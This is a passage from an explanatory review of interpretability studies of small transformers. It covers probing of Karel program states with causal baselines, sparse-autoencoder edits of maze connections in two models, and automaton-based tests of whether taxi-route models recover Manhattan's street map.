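One of these is the end grids, which are in the prompt and which Jin and Rinard calculated with the original meanings. A probe for the real states can use them as a clue to where the robot is heading, but for the flipped robot they point to the wrong side. Another is the model's choice of program. The model writes commands that work under the original meanings, so it may avoid moves that hit obstacles. The flipped robot follows the same commands on the same grid and may hit obstacles more often, which would make its position harder to calculate.

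### Removing the answer from the prompt

An experiment in the study's appendix removes both these advantages. The researchers replaced all the end grids with empty ones and had the model read the original random programs instead of writing its own. The model never saw prompts like these in training, but they still contain the starting grids and the commands, which are all it needs to follow the robot.

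For the state after the commands the model had read so far, the semantic content was as follows:

| | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The advantage over flip has almost disappeared, at 0.7 points for the linear probe and 0.3 or less for the others. For the state after the next command, the drops are now between 0.1 and 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 to 5.9 in the main experiment. So the earlier difference must have depended largely on the end grids or on the model's choice of commands.

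Jin and Rinard still see some evidence in the linear probe's results, because its small advantage grew with the model's accuracy during the second half of training. They also correctly point out that a probe can often infer the flipped state by reflecting the original one, so the absence of a drop doesn't count against an internal representation. But a probe that executes a list of commands would also handle left and right equally well in both versions, so the result doesn't support an internal representation either.

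The adversarial meanings still produced clear drops of 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8 points, which the end grids cannot explain. However, the strongest probe reached 77.7 under rules unrelated to the model's training, so a probe of that size can evidently compute much of the program state itself.

The researchers also broke down the linear probe's adversarial drop into three components, and most of it came from the robot's direction. After two commands, accuracy on direction was 25.4 points lower than with the original meanings, compared with 3.6 points for position and 1.0 for obstacles. Direction remained the largest component for programs of up to eight commands, and the differences in the other two were small. If the adversarial rules were simply harder, one would expect a loss in direction, because they double the number of commands that turn the robot.

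The breakdown doesn't prove that the extra turns caused the drop. A model that represented the robot's real direction would give a probe the same kind of advantage. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers needed a new set of meanings that was as easy to execute as the original but could not be derived from it by reflection.

### Latent causal probing

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) worked out the conditions a fair set of new meanings must satisfy. They describe the experiment with a structural causal model, a diagram showing which quantities influence which others. In Karel, the starting grid and the commands determine a chain of intermediate states that ends in the final grid. The intermediate states are latent variables, which influence the text without appearing in it.

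The argument relies on mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In the introductory example, employees can bring an umbrella because they see rain or because the forecast predicted it. To isolate the forecast's contribution, one would compare ordinary rainy days with rainy days on which the forecast had been changed to sun.

In a probing experiment, the robot's real rules affect the probe's accuracy in three ways. They shape the model's training text, the correct answers used to train the probe, and the correct answers used to test it. Only the effect through the model's training text bears on what the model has learned. The direct way to isolate that effect would be to train another model on text from a world with different rules, then probe that model for the original states. If the second probe did worse, the difference would be due to the model's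 training.

Training another model takes a lot of compute, and for large models it would be impractical. The control with new meanings takes much less because it keeps the model and changes only the probe's rules. But the comparison is different, and Jin and Rinard wanted to know when both lead to the same conclusion.

Let acc(*A*, *B*) be the expected accuracy when the model trains in a world with rules *A*, while the probe trains and is tested on rules *B*. *M* stands for the original rules and *M*′ for the new ones. The new rules form what the researchers call a valid baseline if

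acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*)

acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*)

The new rules must be at least as easy for a probe as the original ones, whether the model trained on matching text or on text from the other world.

Suppose that these conditions hold and that the cheap control produces a drop, so that acc(*M*, *M*) is greater than acc(*M*, *M*′). According to the second condition, a model trained in the other world would give an accuracy on the original rules no higher than acc(*M*, *M*′). It follows that

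acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*, *M*′) > 0

The left side is the result we would get by training the other model, which nobody has done. It must be at least as large as the measured drop. The first condition gives the same guarantee with the two worlds swapped. A drop against a valid baseline therefore shows that the model's training on the original rules made the real states easier to decode.

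Jin and Rinard say that the baselines in their earlier study did not meet these requirements. In the follow-up, they swapped the meanings of turnRight, turnLeft and move, and left the marker commands unchanged. The new rules contain the same mixture of turns and moves as the old ones. The model starts from random weights, so the word "turnRight" initially means nothing to it, and it could have learned either set of rules equally well. Jin and Rinard conclude from this symmetry that the follow-up meets both requirements.

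They also changed the prompts given to the trained model. Each prompt repeated the starting grid in place of the end grid, followed by a random program of 1 to 15 commands, so the prompt gave no clue to the robot's destination.

### States that the training text leaves open

The follow-up also distinguishes two kinds of intermediate state. The training programs have 6 to 10 commands (the paper gives 5 to 9 in one place, which doesn't fit the rest of the design), so the training text shows the results of executing 6 to 10 commands. Jin and Rinard call the states at those points bound, meaning that the training data determines them. The states after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands are free, because other rules could in principle produce different states there and still agree with all the training text.

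Suppose putMarker sent the robot to a random square, and turnRight brought it back, placed a marker and turned it right. If the two commands always occurred together in this order, the final grids would be the same as under the normal rules, but the state between the two commands would differ. A learner shown only the final grids could not determine which rules were correct, and would have to favour the simpler ones for some other reason.

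The researchers trained probes on bound or free states and tested them on each kind, which gave four combinations. By the end of training, the new meanings produced a clear drop in all four for the linear probe and both neural networks, even when the probes were trained only on states after 6 to 10 commands and tested on states after fewer or more. The original meanings therefore kept their advantage at program lengths for which neither the model nor the probe had received a correct answer.

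Approximate accuracies for the two neural-network probes, when they trained and were tested on the same kind of state, were as follows:

| Commands executed | Probe | Original meanings | Drop with new meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 (bound) | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
| 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 (free) | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
| | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

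The probes were more accurate on free states, but the drop was much larger on bound ones. Jin and Rinard conclude that raw accuracy can be misleading about what a model has learned. A likely reason is that the free states include those after only one or two commands, which a probe can easily calculate under any rules, so its accuracy would be high even if the model contributed little.

This is better evidence than the earlier control provided, because the rules are equally hard, the prompt doesn't reveal the destination, and the drops are still substantial. If the symmetry argument holds, the drop is a lower bound on the effect of training, so learning from text about the real robot improved the largest probe's accuracy by at least the 15 points shown in the table.

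When the researchers exchanged only left and right, the drop was around zero, as in the earlier experiment without end grids. The theory allows for this, because a drop is sufficient evidence of an effect but an effect can exist without one. A probe that can read the original state can often swap left and right in it.

The 15 points leave open what the model has learned. It may track the robot's position and direction command by command, but a less complete representation could also help the probe. For example, the model might represent turnLeft and turnRight by opposite vectors because their effects cancel out. Adding the vectors for the commands so far would then give the robot's net turn. That sum would help a probe with the real rules, and help it less once one of the two words meant "move", even if the model never calculated a position. Exchanging left and right would make little difference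 to this representation, which also fits the results.

Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), concludes that the experiments provide strong evidence that language models can learn the latent variables behind their training text. The follow-up rules out the explanation that the model represents only a list of arbitrary symbols, since training on the real rules affected what the probes could recover. But a model could represent much more than that without keeping a complete running record of the robot's situation, and a drop in probe accuracy cannot measure how close it comes.

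### Programs without branches, and activations without edits

The programs in both studies have no loops or conditions, which makes the robot's states easier to follow than in almost any real code. With a loop, a single written command would correspond to several states, one for each repetition. With a condition such as "if there is an obstacle ahead, turn left", the robot's situation would determine which command it executes next, so an error about an obstacle could change the rest of the route. Without loops or conditions, the robot's direction depends only on its starting direction and the turns so far, and obstacles matter only when they block a move. Jin told MIT News that the simplicity of the language and the small size of the model limit the conclusions, and that he planned to study a more general setting.

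The other limitation is that Jin and Rinard never changed the model's activations to see what it would write next. Rinard said in MIT News that the results are consistent with the model using its internal representation to solve the navigation problem, but that whether it does so is an open question, which "our experiments are not designed to answer".

An experiment on the activations could test whether the model relies on the direction they encode. Suppose the robot faces south and has to go one square east. The model should write turnLeft and then move. If a researcher changed only the encoded direction, from south to north, a model that relied on it should write turnRight instead of turnLeft.

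## Editing maze connections inside the model

The Karel experiments left open whether a model uses the information in its activations. Spies and colleagues tested this on mazes, in a study they posted in December 2024 and presented in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They count a representation as a world model only if the network uses it, following a definition by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner.

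For example, if a researcher edits the activations to add the missing connection in the maze printed earlier, a model that relies on its encoded maze should step directly from the origin to the target.

### Two models with different position codes

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers and picked the best one for each of two ways of encoding token positions. Attention needs a position code because comparing two tokens' embeddings doesn't reveal how far apart the tokens are.

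| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position code | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Length of the residual stream vector | 512 | 512 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Stan learns a separate vector for each of 512 positions and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer, so the residual stream carries information about position together with information about the maze. Terry uses a rotary code, which acts when an attention head compares two tokens to compute how much attention to assign. The code rotates the vectors being compared by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, so the result depends on the distance between the tokens. It adds nothing to the residual stream. Stan has 262,144 more parameters than Terry, which is the size of Stan's table of position vectors (512 × 512).

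The training data contained five-by-five mazes with every square connected and six-by-six mazes with fewer connections. Both kinds sat on a seven-by-seven grid, so all 49 square tokens appeared in the data. None of the mazes had loops.

### How the first layer joins two squares

Each connection takes up four tokens: a square, a connector symbol, the neighbouring square and a semicolon. The first square is three tokens before the semicolon, and the second is one token before it. Spies and colleagues found that three of the eight first-layer heads in the Stan model, and all four in the Terry model, attend from each semicolon to one or both of these positions.

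A head multiplies the embedding of each token it attends to by a learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the semicolon. Together, the heads write

connection vector = Σ *a*(*h*, *c*) · *W*ₕ · *t*(*c*)

The sum runs over the heads *h* and the two squares *c* of the connection, where *t*(*c*) is the embedding of a square, *W*ₕ is the head's matrix and *a*(*h*, *c*) is the head's attention to that square. The semicolon has the same embedding everywhere in the prompt, but it now holds information about one particular connection.

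Stan's three heads divide the squares between them in a chessboard pattern. One head mainly attends to even squares, whose coordinates add up to an even number, and another mainly attends to odd squares. The third also attends more to odd squares, but it splits its attention more often and sometimes substitutes for the second. Any two neighbouring squares include one even and one odd square, so the heads cover both ends of every connection. For the entry (1,2)–(1,3), the even head attends one token back to (1,3), and the odd head attends three tokens back to (1,2). If the entry lists the squares in the opposite order, the heads swap distances and still copy the same two squares.

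The attention scores show how Stan does this. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, a head's score for a square at position *j*, seen from a semicolon at position *i*, is

score = *q*(semicolon) · *k*(square) + *q*(position *i*) · *k*(position *j*) + cross terms

where *q* and *k* are the vectors that the head computes for the comparison. In the even head, the first product is larger for even squares. The second product has high values in a diagonal band at every fourth position, which probably directs attention to tokens one and three places back. Token identity therefore selects the colour, and position selects the entry.

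Terry's heads are less regular. They seem to specialise in even or odd squares only within particular regions of the grid, and the researchers could not find a clear overall pattern.

In jirpy, an early layer may combine the two squares of each entry before another layer collects the entries. The heads in Stan and Terry perform the first step. But Spies and colleagues studied the separate records at the semicolons, so their results don't show whether a later layer collects them into one vector.

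### Finding features without choosing them in advance

Earlier attempts to edit maze connections along linear probe directions had failed. A probe can also detect only the facts a researcher has specified, and the network may organise its information differently. For example, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on Sudoku organises information by rows, columns and boxes, although an analyst might expect a record of each square.

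Spies and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features and then reconstructs the activation from them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations, which amount to

*f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*x*′ = *Bf* + *b*

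The input *x* is the residual stream vector, *f* lists the strength of each feature, and *x*′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices *A* and *B* and the constants *a* and *b*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature's strength is zero unless its total is positive. Each column of *B* is a feature's direction in the residual stream. For Stan and Terry, *x* has 512 entries and *f* has 2,048, four times as many.

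In mazes, the constants help separate connections that share a square. If the first layer only added copies of the two squares, the vectors for (1,2)–(1,3) and (1,2)–(1,1) would overlap, because both would contain (1,2). With a sufficiently negative constant, a feature can stay at zero when only one of its squares is present and switch on when both are.

Training minimises a loss with two parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which Spies and colleagues cite for the method, the loss is

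loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *α* · (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … )

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second part penalises active features, with strength *α*. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, without a penalty the autoencoder could reconstruct its input but fail to separate it into meaningful features, while too strong a penalty would lose information. The maze researchers set *α* to 0.01. They also used ghost gradients, which help keep features from going permanently inactive during training. On average, 20.9 features were active at once in Terry's autoencoder and 28.4 in Stan's.

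Researchers usually use such a large set of features because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. The connections alone would not require superposition, because a seven-by-seven grid has 84 possible connections between neighbouring squares and a 512-dimensional vector has room for 84 perpendicular directions. The autoencoder may therefore have been useful here mainly for separating connections from other information at the same positions.

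Editing a feature is informative about the model only if the autoencoder preserves what later layers use. When the researchers replaced the original activations with reconstructions, the average error per token stayed at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. Replacing them with zeros raised it to 8.52 for Terry and 8.61 for Stan. This measure is a weak check on Terry, because its error rose by only about 4% even when zeros removed all the information in the activations. Terry's path in an example maze stayed the same with the reconstruction, which is more relevant evidence.

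### One feature in Terry and two in Stan

An autoencoder doesn't label its features, so the researchers had to find the ones that encode connections. They first compared which features were active in mazes with and without a particular connection. This worked in some cases, but adding or removing a connection can also change the route, which changes many features related to the path. The features that encode connections also changed by different amounts.

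They then trained a decision tree for each connection. A decision tree classifies an example by comparing one feature after another with a threshold. Each tree received the feature values at a semicolon and predicted whether the entry just before it was that tree's connection, such as (4,4)–(4,5). Each tree had 10,000 examples, half of them with the connection. The features that the tree relied on were the candidates for editing.

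Although the autoencoder learned its features without labels, the researchers used labels to choose among them. They looked for features that represent connections because the prompt describes the maze by its connections. The most common features in both autoencoders were more diffuse, and the researchers found them harder to interpret. They suggest that a stronger penalty might suppress these features.

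In Terry, a single feature almost perfectly indicated whether a given connection was present. In Stan, this took two features, one specific to the connection and another, feature 1422, that appeared in the trees for all the connections. The researchers describe feature 1422 as a somewhat generic semicolon feature. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so the result does not depend on a single autoencoder training run.

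Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan uses two features because it doesn't fully separate the maze from its position codes, which share the residual stream. They argue that this also explains why edits based on linear probes had failed. Suppose a probe finds the direction

*w* = *u* + *βs*

where *u* is specific to one connection, *s* is the shared semicolon feature, and *β* is how much of it the probe has included. The probe can decode the connection well with this mixture. But pushing the activation along *w* changes the shared feature too, and could disrupt the very code that later layers read. In Terry, one direction per connection should be enough.

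If this explanation is right, edits along probe directions should work in Terry and fail in Stan. The researchers don't report that comparison, and the earlier failures could have had other causes. The probes may have found directions that the network ignores, as in the experiments of Emneby and colleagues. The location of the edits may also matter. If later steps use the records at the semicolons, changing the copy that Ivanitskiy and colleagues decoded at the path-start token would leave those records intact.

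The contrast between one feature and two also comes from comparing just one model of each type, and the models differ in their number of heads as well as their position codes. Attributing the difference to position codes alone would require more pairs of models.

### Comparing the heads with the features

The attention analysis and the autoencoder gave two independent descriptions of how a connection appears in the residual stream. If both are right, the vector that the heads write for (1,2)–(1,3) should point in roughly the same direction as the feature for that connection, rather than any of the autoencoder's other features.

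Spies and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the heads, they used the sum given above, with attention weights averaged over 100 examples. For the autoencoder, they had to combine Stan's two features:

feature vector = specific feature − 0.6 × shared feature

The agreement was excellent only with this correction. The coefficient of −0.6 was chosen to maximise the similarity, so the agreement looks somewhat better than it would in an independent test. But a single coefficient applied to every connection cannot by itself match dozens of features to the right pairs of squares.

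Cosine similarity leaves out the MLP, which transforms the vector after the heads and before it reaches the autoencoder, so the researchers also tested the link by changing the heads' outputs. In 500 examples, at the semicolon after a given connection, they replaced one head's output with its average over mazes without that connection and measured how much the connection's feature changed.

Replacing the outputs of Stan's connection heads changed the features, and each head affected the part of the maze that the attention analysis had assigned to it. Terry's features also changed, though again without a clear division between heads. The researchers scaled each head's effects separately, setting its largest effect to 100%. The results therefore show which connections a head affects most, but not how much it contributes compared with other heads.

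These checks show how the first layer builds the features, but not that later layers use them, because the checks measure features rather than routes.

### Opening and closing passages

To test the route, Spies and colleagues ran a maze through the first layer, converted the residual stream into features and changed one feature. They then passed the reconstructed stream to the remaining five layers. They added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value observed in a small set of examples, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made the change at every semicolon and repeated the test on 200 examples for each connection.

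Terry's feature 250 encodes the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In one example, the maze in the prompt lacked this connection, and Terry produced the correct path with the unedited reconstruction. Switching on feature 250, with the same prompt, changed the path to the one that would be correct if those squares were connected.

The researchers counted an edit as successful if the model acted as though the connection had appeared or disappeared. They included only examples that the model had solved correctly before the edit. The results were as follows:

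| | Adding a connection | Removing a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Terry | more effective than removing | less effective than adding |
| Stan | succeeded in 35% of cases | failed in every case |

Adding a connection to a maze without loops creates a second route between some squares, and a successful edit makes the model follow the new one. Removing a connection from such a maze would cut it in two, leaving no valid route if the connection was on the path. The removal tests therefore used prompts with an extra connection, which the edit was meant to remove.

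The longer prompt used for removal contained more connections than Stan's training examples, and Stan could not solve these mazes even before the edit, so its failures at removal are not evidence about its features. Spies and colleagues attribute the problem to Stan's learned position codes. Of all the models they trained, only those with rotary codes could solve any mazes with more connections than the training examples. This result is better evidence for an effect of position codes than the comparison of Stan's and Terry's features, because it covers many models.

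Stan's attention heads suggest how the longer prompt could cause problems. Up to about position 100, they attend to the tokens one and three places before each semicolon, but after that they attend five and seven places back. Since each entry has four tokens, they then copy the squares of the previous connection. A complete list for a five-by-five maze has 24 connections and ends at position 96, so the change begins roughly where those lists end. After the change, Stan would write the wrong connection at many semicolons.

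Switching on a feature avoids this problem because it adds a connection without adding tokens. The edit worked in 35% of cases for Stan, even though the researchers switched the feature on at semicolons that belonged to other connections, where it would normally be off. Stan's later layers can therefore sometimes handle an extra connection, although the model fails when the text supplies one. The researchers tested only one extra connection at a time, which is much less than solving larger mazes in general.

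### Why adding works better than removing

With Stan's removal tests excluded, only Terry provides evidence that adding connections works better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on the absence of those signs. This would fit the text format, which never mentions walls.

Adding a connection also changes the model's activations much more than removing one. An added connection has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers added its feature at every semicolon. In a maze with 24 connections, that produces 24 strong copies of a feature that would normally be active once. Removing a connection changes the activations almost entirely at one semicolon, because the feature is already near zero at the others. A fairer comparison would add the feature at a single semicolon, or vary the number of copies and record how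 the success rate changes.

Removing a connection's feature may also leave other evidence of the connection in place. The two square tokens are still next to the connector symbol in the prompt, and the edit doesn't change the activations at those positions, so later heads could look up the connection there. Some of the harder-to-interpret features at the semicolon might also carry information about it. If so, setting one feature to zero would remove only one of several copies, and Terry could still use the connection even though it normally uses that feature to detect it.

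Later layers evidently respond to the strength of a feature, not just to whether it is on. In another experiment, the researchers set every added feature to 10 instead of its observed maximum, and the edits mostly became less effective. The feature for the connection (4,4)–(4,5) reached a maximum of about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so a value of 10 is more than twice the maximum in Terry but below it in Stan.

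The reported results don include a control that switches on unrelated features to the same degree, which would measure how often a disturbed model takes the researchers' intended shortcut by chance. A large disturbance might make wall crossings like jirpy's more common, and some of them would happen to follow that shortcut. Because the researchers started from correctly solved mazes, the crossings must have appeared after the edit, but this doesn't show that the particular feature caused them. The example with feature 250 suggests a specific effect, since Terry's whole path matched the altered maze, but a single example cannot establish the chance rate.

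Selecting only correctly solved mazes also affects the success rates. It is reasonable to exclude mazes the model could not solve anyway, and both models solve about 95% of ordinary ones. However, the removal tests use less ordinary mazes, with loops and extra connections. Those that remain after selection may be the easier ones, so the success rates for adding and removing connections may come from mazes of different difficulty.

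### From connections to a route

The edits show that, at least in some cases, the layers after the first use the connection features when they produce a path. These edits are more like changing the prompt than the Othello edits were, because each feature represents a connection that is, or could be, in the prompt's list, while the disc colours never appeared in the Othello text.

Spies and colleagues made their edits immediately after the first layer and did not work out how the remaining five layers use the connections to find a route, which is the harder part of solving a maze. If each layer followed a passage by one square, the five layers would cover only five steps, too few to plan a 15-step route before the first move. The model might instead combine several connections in each layer, work from both ends of the route, or rely on rules of thumb that usually give the right direction.

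Researchers have found different search methods in other transformers. The model in *From Memories to Maps* (2025) learns about a maze from records of earlier moves. It marks the records on the path to the goal, starting at the goal and working outwards. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), models trained on general graphs search from every point at once.

The order of the maze text limits which of these methods Stan and Terry could use. The connection list comes before the target, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so activations at the semicolons cannot depend on the target, and the models cannot mark the semicolons along the route starting from the goal. Any search directed at the goal must happen at the target token or later, using the completed connection records. A search that doesn't depend on the goal could begin within the list, but each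 semicolon would have access only to the connections listed so far. Editing features in the later layers, at the target and along the path, could help distinguish these possibilities.

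## Behavioural tests of the taxi models

Vafa and colleagues studied the taxi models almost entirely through their outputs, whereas the maze researchers edited a model's activations and checked how its route changed. They tested which continuations a taxi model allows after a given series of turns, and whether those continuations are consistent with a single street map. They concluded that the models give legal and often optimal directions without having recovered the map.

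### From trip records to three models

The researchers began with about 3.4 million Manhattan taxi trips from early 2014 and matched each pickup and drop-off point to the nearest intersection. Both shortest-path sets use these pairs of intersections as the ends of their routes. For the noisy set, the researchers made 50 sets of street lengths, each time lengthening every street by a random amount, as traffic might. The random walks don't use the trip records. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes a random available street at every step, for a randomly chosen length of up to 100. The intersection where it stops becomes the destination listed at the front of the sequence.

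| Training set | Sequences | Tokens | Model analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 layers, 89.3 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |

Vafa and colleagues trained both sizes of model on each set and kept whichever predicted held-out rides better. As a result, the shortest-path model is smaller than the other two, as well as being trained on different data. The other two are the same size, so they are easier to compare. The noisy set is smaller than the random-walk set, but training went through it five times and through the random walks only once, so the noisy model processed more tokens in total.

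The models planned routes very well. The researchers gave them unseen pairs of origins and destinations and always took the most probable next token. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path in 97% of its routes, and 94% of the noisy model's routes were shortest under at least one of the altered sets of street lengths.

### Why nearly perfect prediction is not enough

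The next-token test, a common check on such models, measures how often a model's most probable next token after a partial ride is legal. All three models scored 100% after rounding, though none was perfect. An average intersection has 2.15 exits, so picking one of the eight directions at random would give a legal move only about 27% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues describe the city as a deterministic finite automaton to specify what a high score leaves out. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and fixed rules that determine which state each token leads to. An illegal token leads to a permanent reject state. In the taxi automaton, a state combines the current intersection and the destination, and one more state represents a finished ride.

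Let *W*(*q*) be the set of all continuations that are legal from state *q*, and let *M*(*s*) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after the sequence *s*. The model recovers the automaton if

*M*(*s*) = *W*(*q*) for every valid state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it

In theory, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above zero. Real transformers give every token some probability, so the researchers replace zero with a higher threshold, normally 0.01.

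Perfect next-token prediction would guarantee recovery. A model that accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence also accepts every legal continuation, one token at a time, and rejects every illegal continuation at its first illegal token. This condition is much stricter than the next-token test, which checks only the top prediction and reports an average. A model could pass the test by predicting one legal exit from each intersection, even if it had learned nothing about the other exits.

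A model can also come close to perfect prediction without coming close to recovering the underlying state. Vafa and colleagues demonstrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even after someone has made a line of four. The only illegal move is to choose a full column, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. Their example is a hypothetical model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of one in seven.

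On a board with 1,000 rows, this model's predictions are legal in about 99.3% of states. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full in only one of 1,001 cases, and all seven columns usually have space. The model contains no information about the board, but it would score almost perfectly on a next-move test.

### Continuations that separate two states

The remedy comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata. In an automaton with no redundant states, any two states can be told apart by a continuation that is legal from only one of them. Even the shortest such continuation may be long, and for one pair of Connect-4 boards that the researchers give as an example, it has four moves.

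They define the Myhill-Nerode boundary between *q*₁ and *q*₂ as the set of continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and that are legal from both until the last token. The model's boundary is defined in the same way, using continuations that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂.

In a toy map, for example, the only exit from junction A leads east to junction C, and the only exit from junction B leads east to junction D. A taxi can go only north from C and only south from D.

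| Start | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| A | east | north |
| B | east | south |

A model that treats A and B alike correctly predicts east at both junctions, so it passes the next-move test there. The boundary between A and B contains one continuation, "east, north", which is legal from A and illegal from B. The model should accept this continuation after a ride ending at A and reject it after a ride ending at B, but because it treats the two junctions alike, it must give the same answer both times. A next-move test at C and D would reveal the mistake one step later, but in a large city such cases could easily have little effect on the average score.

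The researchers turn this into two scores, which they average over many pairs of states:

distinction recall = |true boundary ∩ continuations accepted after *s*₁ but not *s*₂| / |true boundary|

distinction precision = |model's boundary ∩ continuations legal from *q*₁ but not *q*₂| / |model's boundary|

The vertical bars give the number of members in a set, and ∩ stands for the members that two sets share. Recall is the fraction of real differences that the model detects, and precision is the fraction of the differences the model makes that are real. On the toy map, the model's recall for A and B is zero. The uniform Connect-4 model also has zero recall for every pair of boards.

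Something like this confusion occurs in trained models. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned sequence models on many small datasets to see which inputs the models would treat as similar. On Othello and on a simple task of moving along a line of positions, the models tended to group different states together when they had the same legal next moves.

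The third score, compression precision, tests for the opposite mistake. Both sequences lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty and the model should accept the same continuations after each. Suppose a second road leads to junction C, and the model gives "north" a probability of 0.6 when the taxi arrives from A and 0.005 when it arrives by the other road. With a threshold of 0.01, the model accepts north in one case and rejects it in the other, so it fails to compress the two routes into one state.

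### The scores

Vafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each model's last layer to recover the current intersection. These are the results on all five measures:

| | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
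| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three models have excellent scores in the first two columns but differ sharply in the others. The two models trained on efficient routes detected less than a quarter of the real differences between states (distinction) and almost never treated two routes to the same state as equivalent (compression). The random-walk model was almost flawless on distinction but failed compression half the time.

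The low distinction recall of the first two models is partly due to their training data. The automaton accepts any legal route that ends at the destination, including one that circles the block, but the shortest-path model's training routes never do that. A perfect route planner with an exact map of Manhattan would also give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, and this test would penalise it for that.

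The compression test has a similar problem with the noisy model. The turns so far are evidence about which set of street lengths produced the route, so even an ideal predictor might give different predictions after two routes to the same place.

Neither objection applies to the random walks. What comes next in a random walk depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far, and the researchers always compared two routes with the same number of moves. An ideal predictor would therefore get a perfect compression score, so the random-walk model's 0.50 is a real shortfall and the most informative number in the table.

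The size of the shortfall is harder to judge, because the compression test is very strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after the first route, then checked whether every token in them had a probability above 0.01 after the second. One token below the threshold gives the pair a score of zero. If each continuation has 50 moves, a pair undergoes about 1,500 checks. If just 0.05% of those checks failed independently, about half the pairs would score zero. Real failures probably cluster, so 0.05% is not an estimate of the model's error rate, but the calculation shows that a score of 0.50 doesn't mean the model gets half its continuations wrong.

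The length of the continuations also makes a large difference. When the researchers compared only the next token, the random-walk model scored 100% on compression. They rightly take this as evidence that tests need to compare longer continuations. The result is also consistent with a model that usually treats the two routes as equivalent but has more chances to make a mistake over a longer continuation.

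The distinction test is more lenient because it uses pairs of states chosen at random from the whole city. Two random intersections will often differ in their exits, either immediately or after a turn or two. Pairs as similar as A and B on the toy map are probably rare, so a score near 1.00 does not show that the model can distinguish the hardest pairs.

The scores also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run, the random-walk model's results were as follows:

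| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts nearly everything, so it rarely gives different answers for two routes, whether they lead to the same state or to different ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, since it never scores well on all three measures. That seems too harsh for a threshold of 0.0001, where it comes fairly close. The shortest-path model scores only 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29 there, so the ranking of the two models is more stable across thresholds than the judgment of whether the better one is coherent.

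A transformer can pass these tests, so the taxi models' low scores aren't the result of an impossible standard. An Othello model trained on random legal games, from earlier work by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. Another model from that work, trained on championship games, scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures.

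### Drawing the map implied by the routes

Scores like these are hard to picture, so Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes. They chose 6,400 random pairs of intersections, had each model generate a route for every pair, and looked for a map consistent with those routes.

Their algorithm starts with all the real intersections in their real places and no streets. It then follows each ride turn by turn from its origin:

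1. If the map already has a street in the direction of the turn, the algorithm follows it.
2. If not, but Manhattan has one, the algorithm draws the real street.
3. If Manhattan has no such street, the algorithm invents one. It picks the nearby intersection from which the ride can continue for the greatest number of turns.

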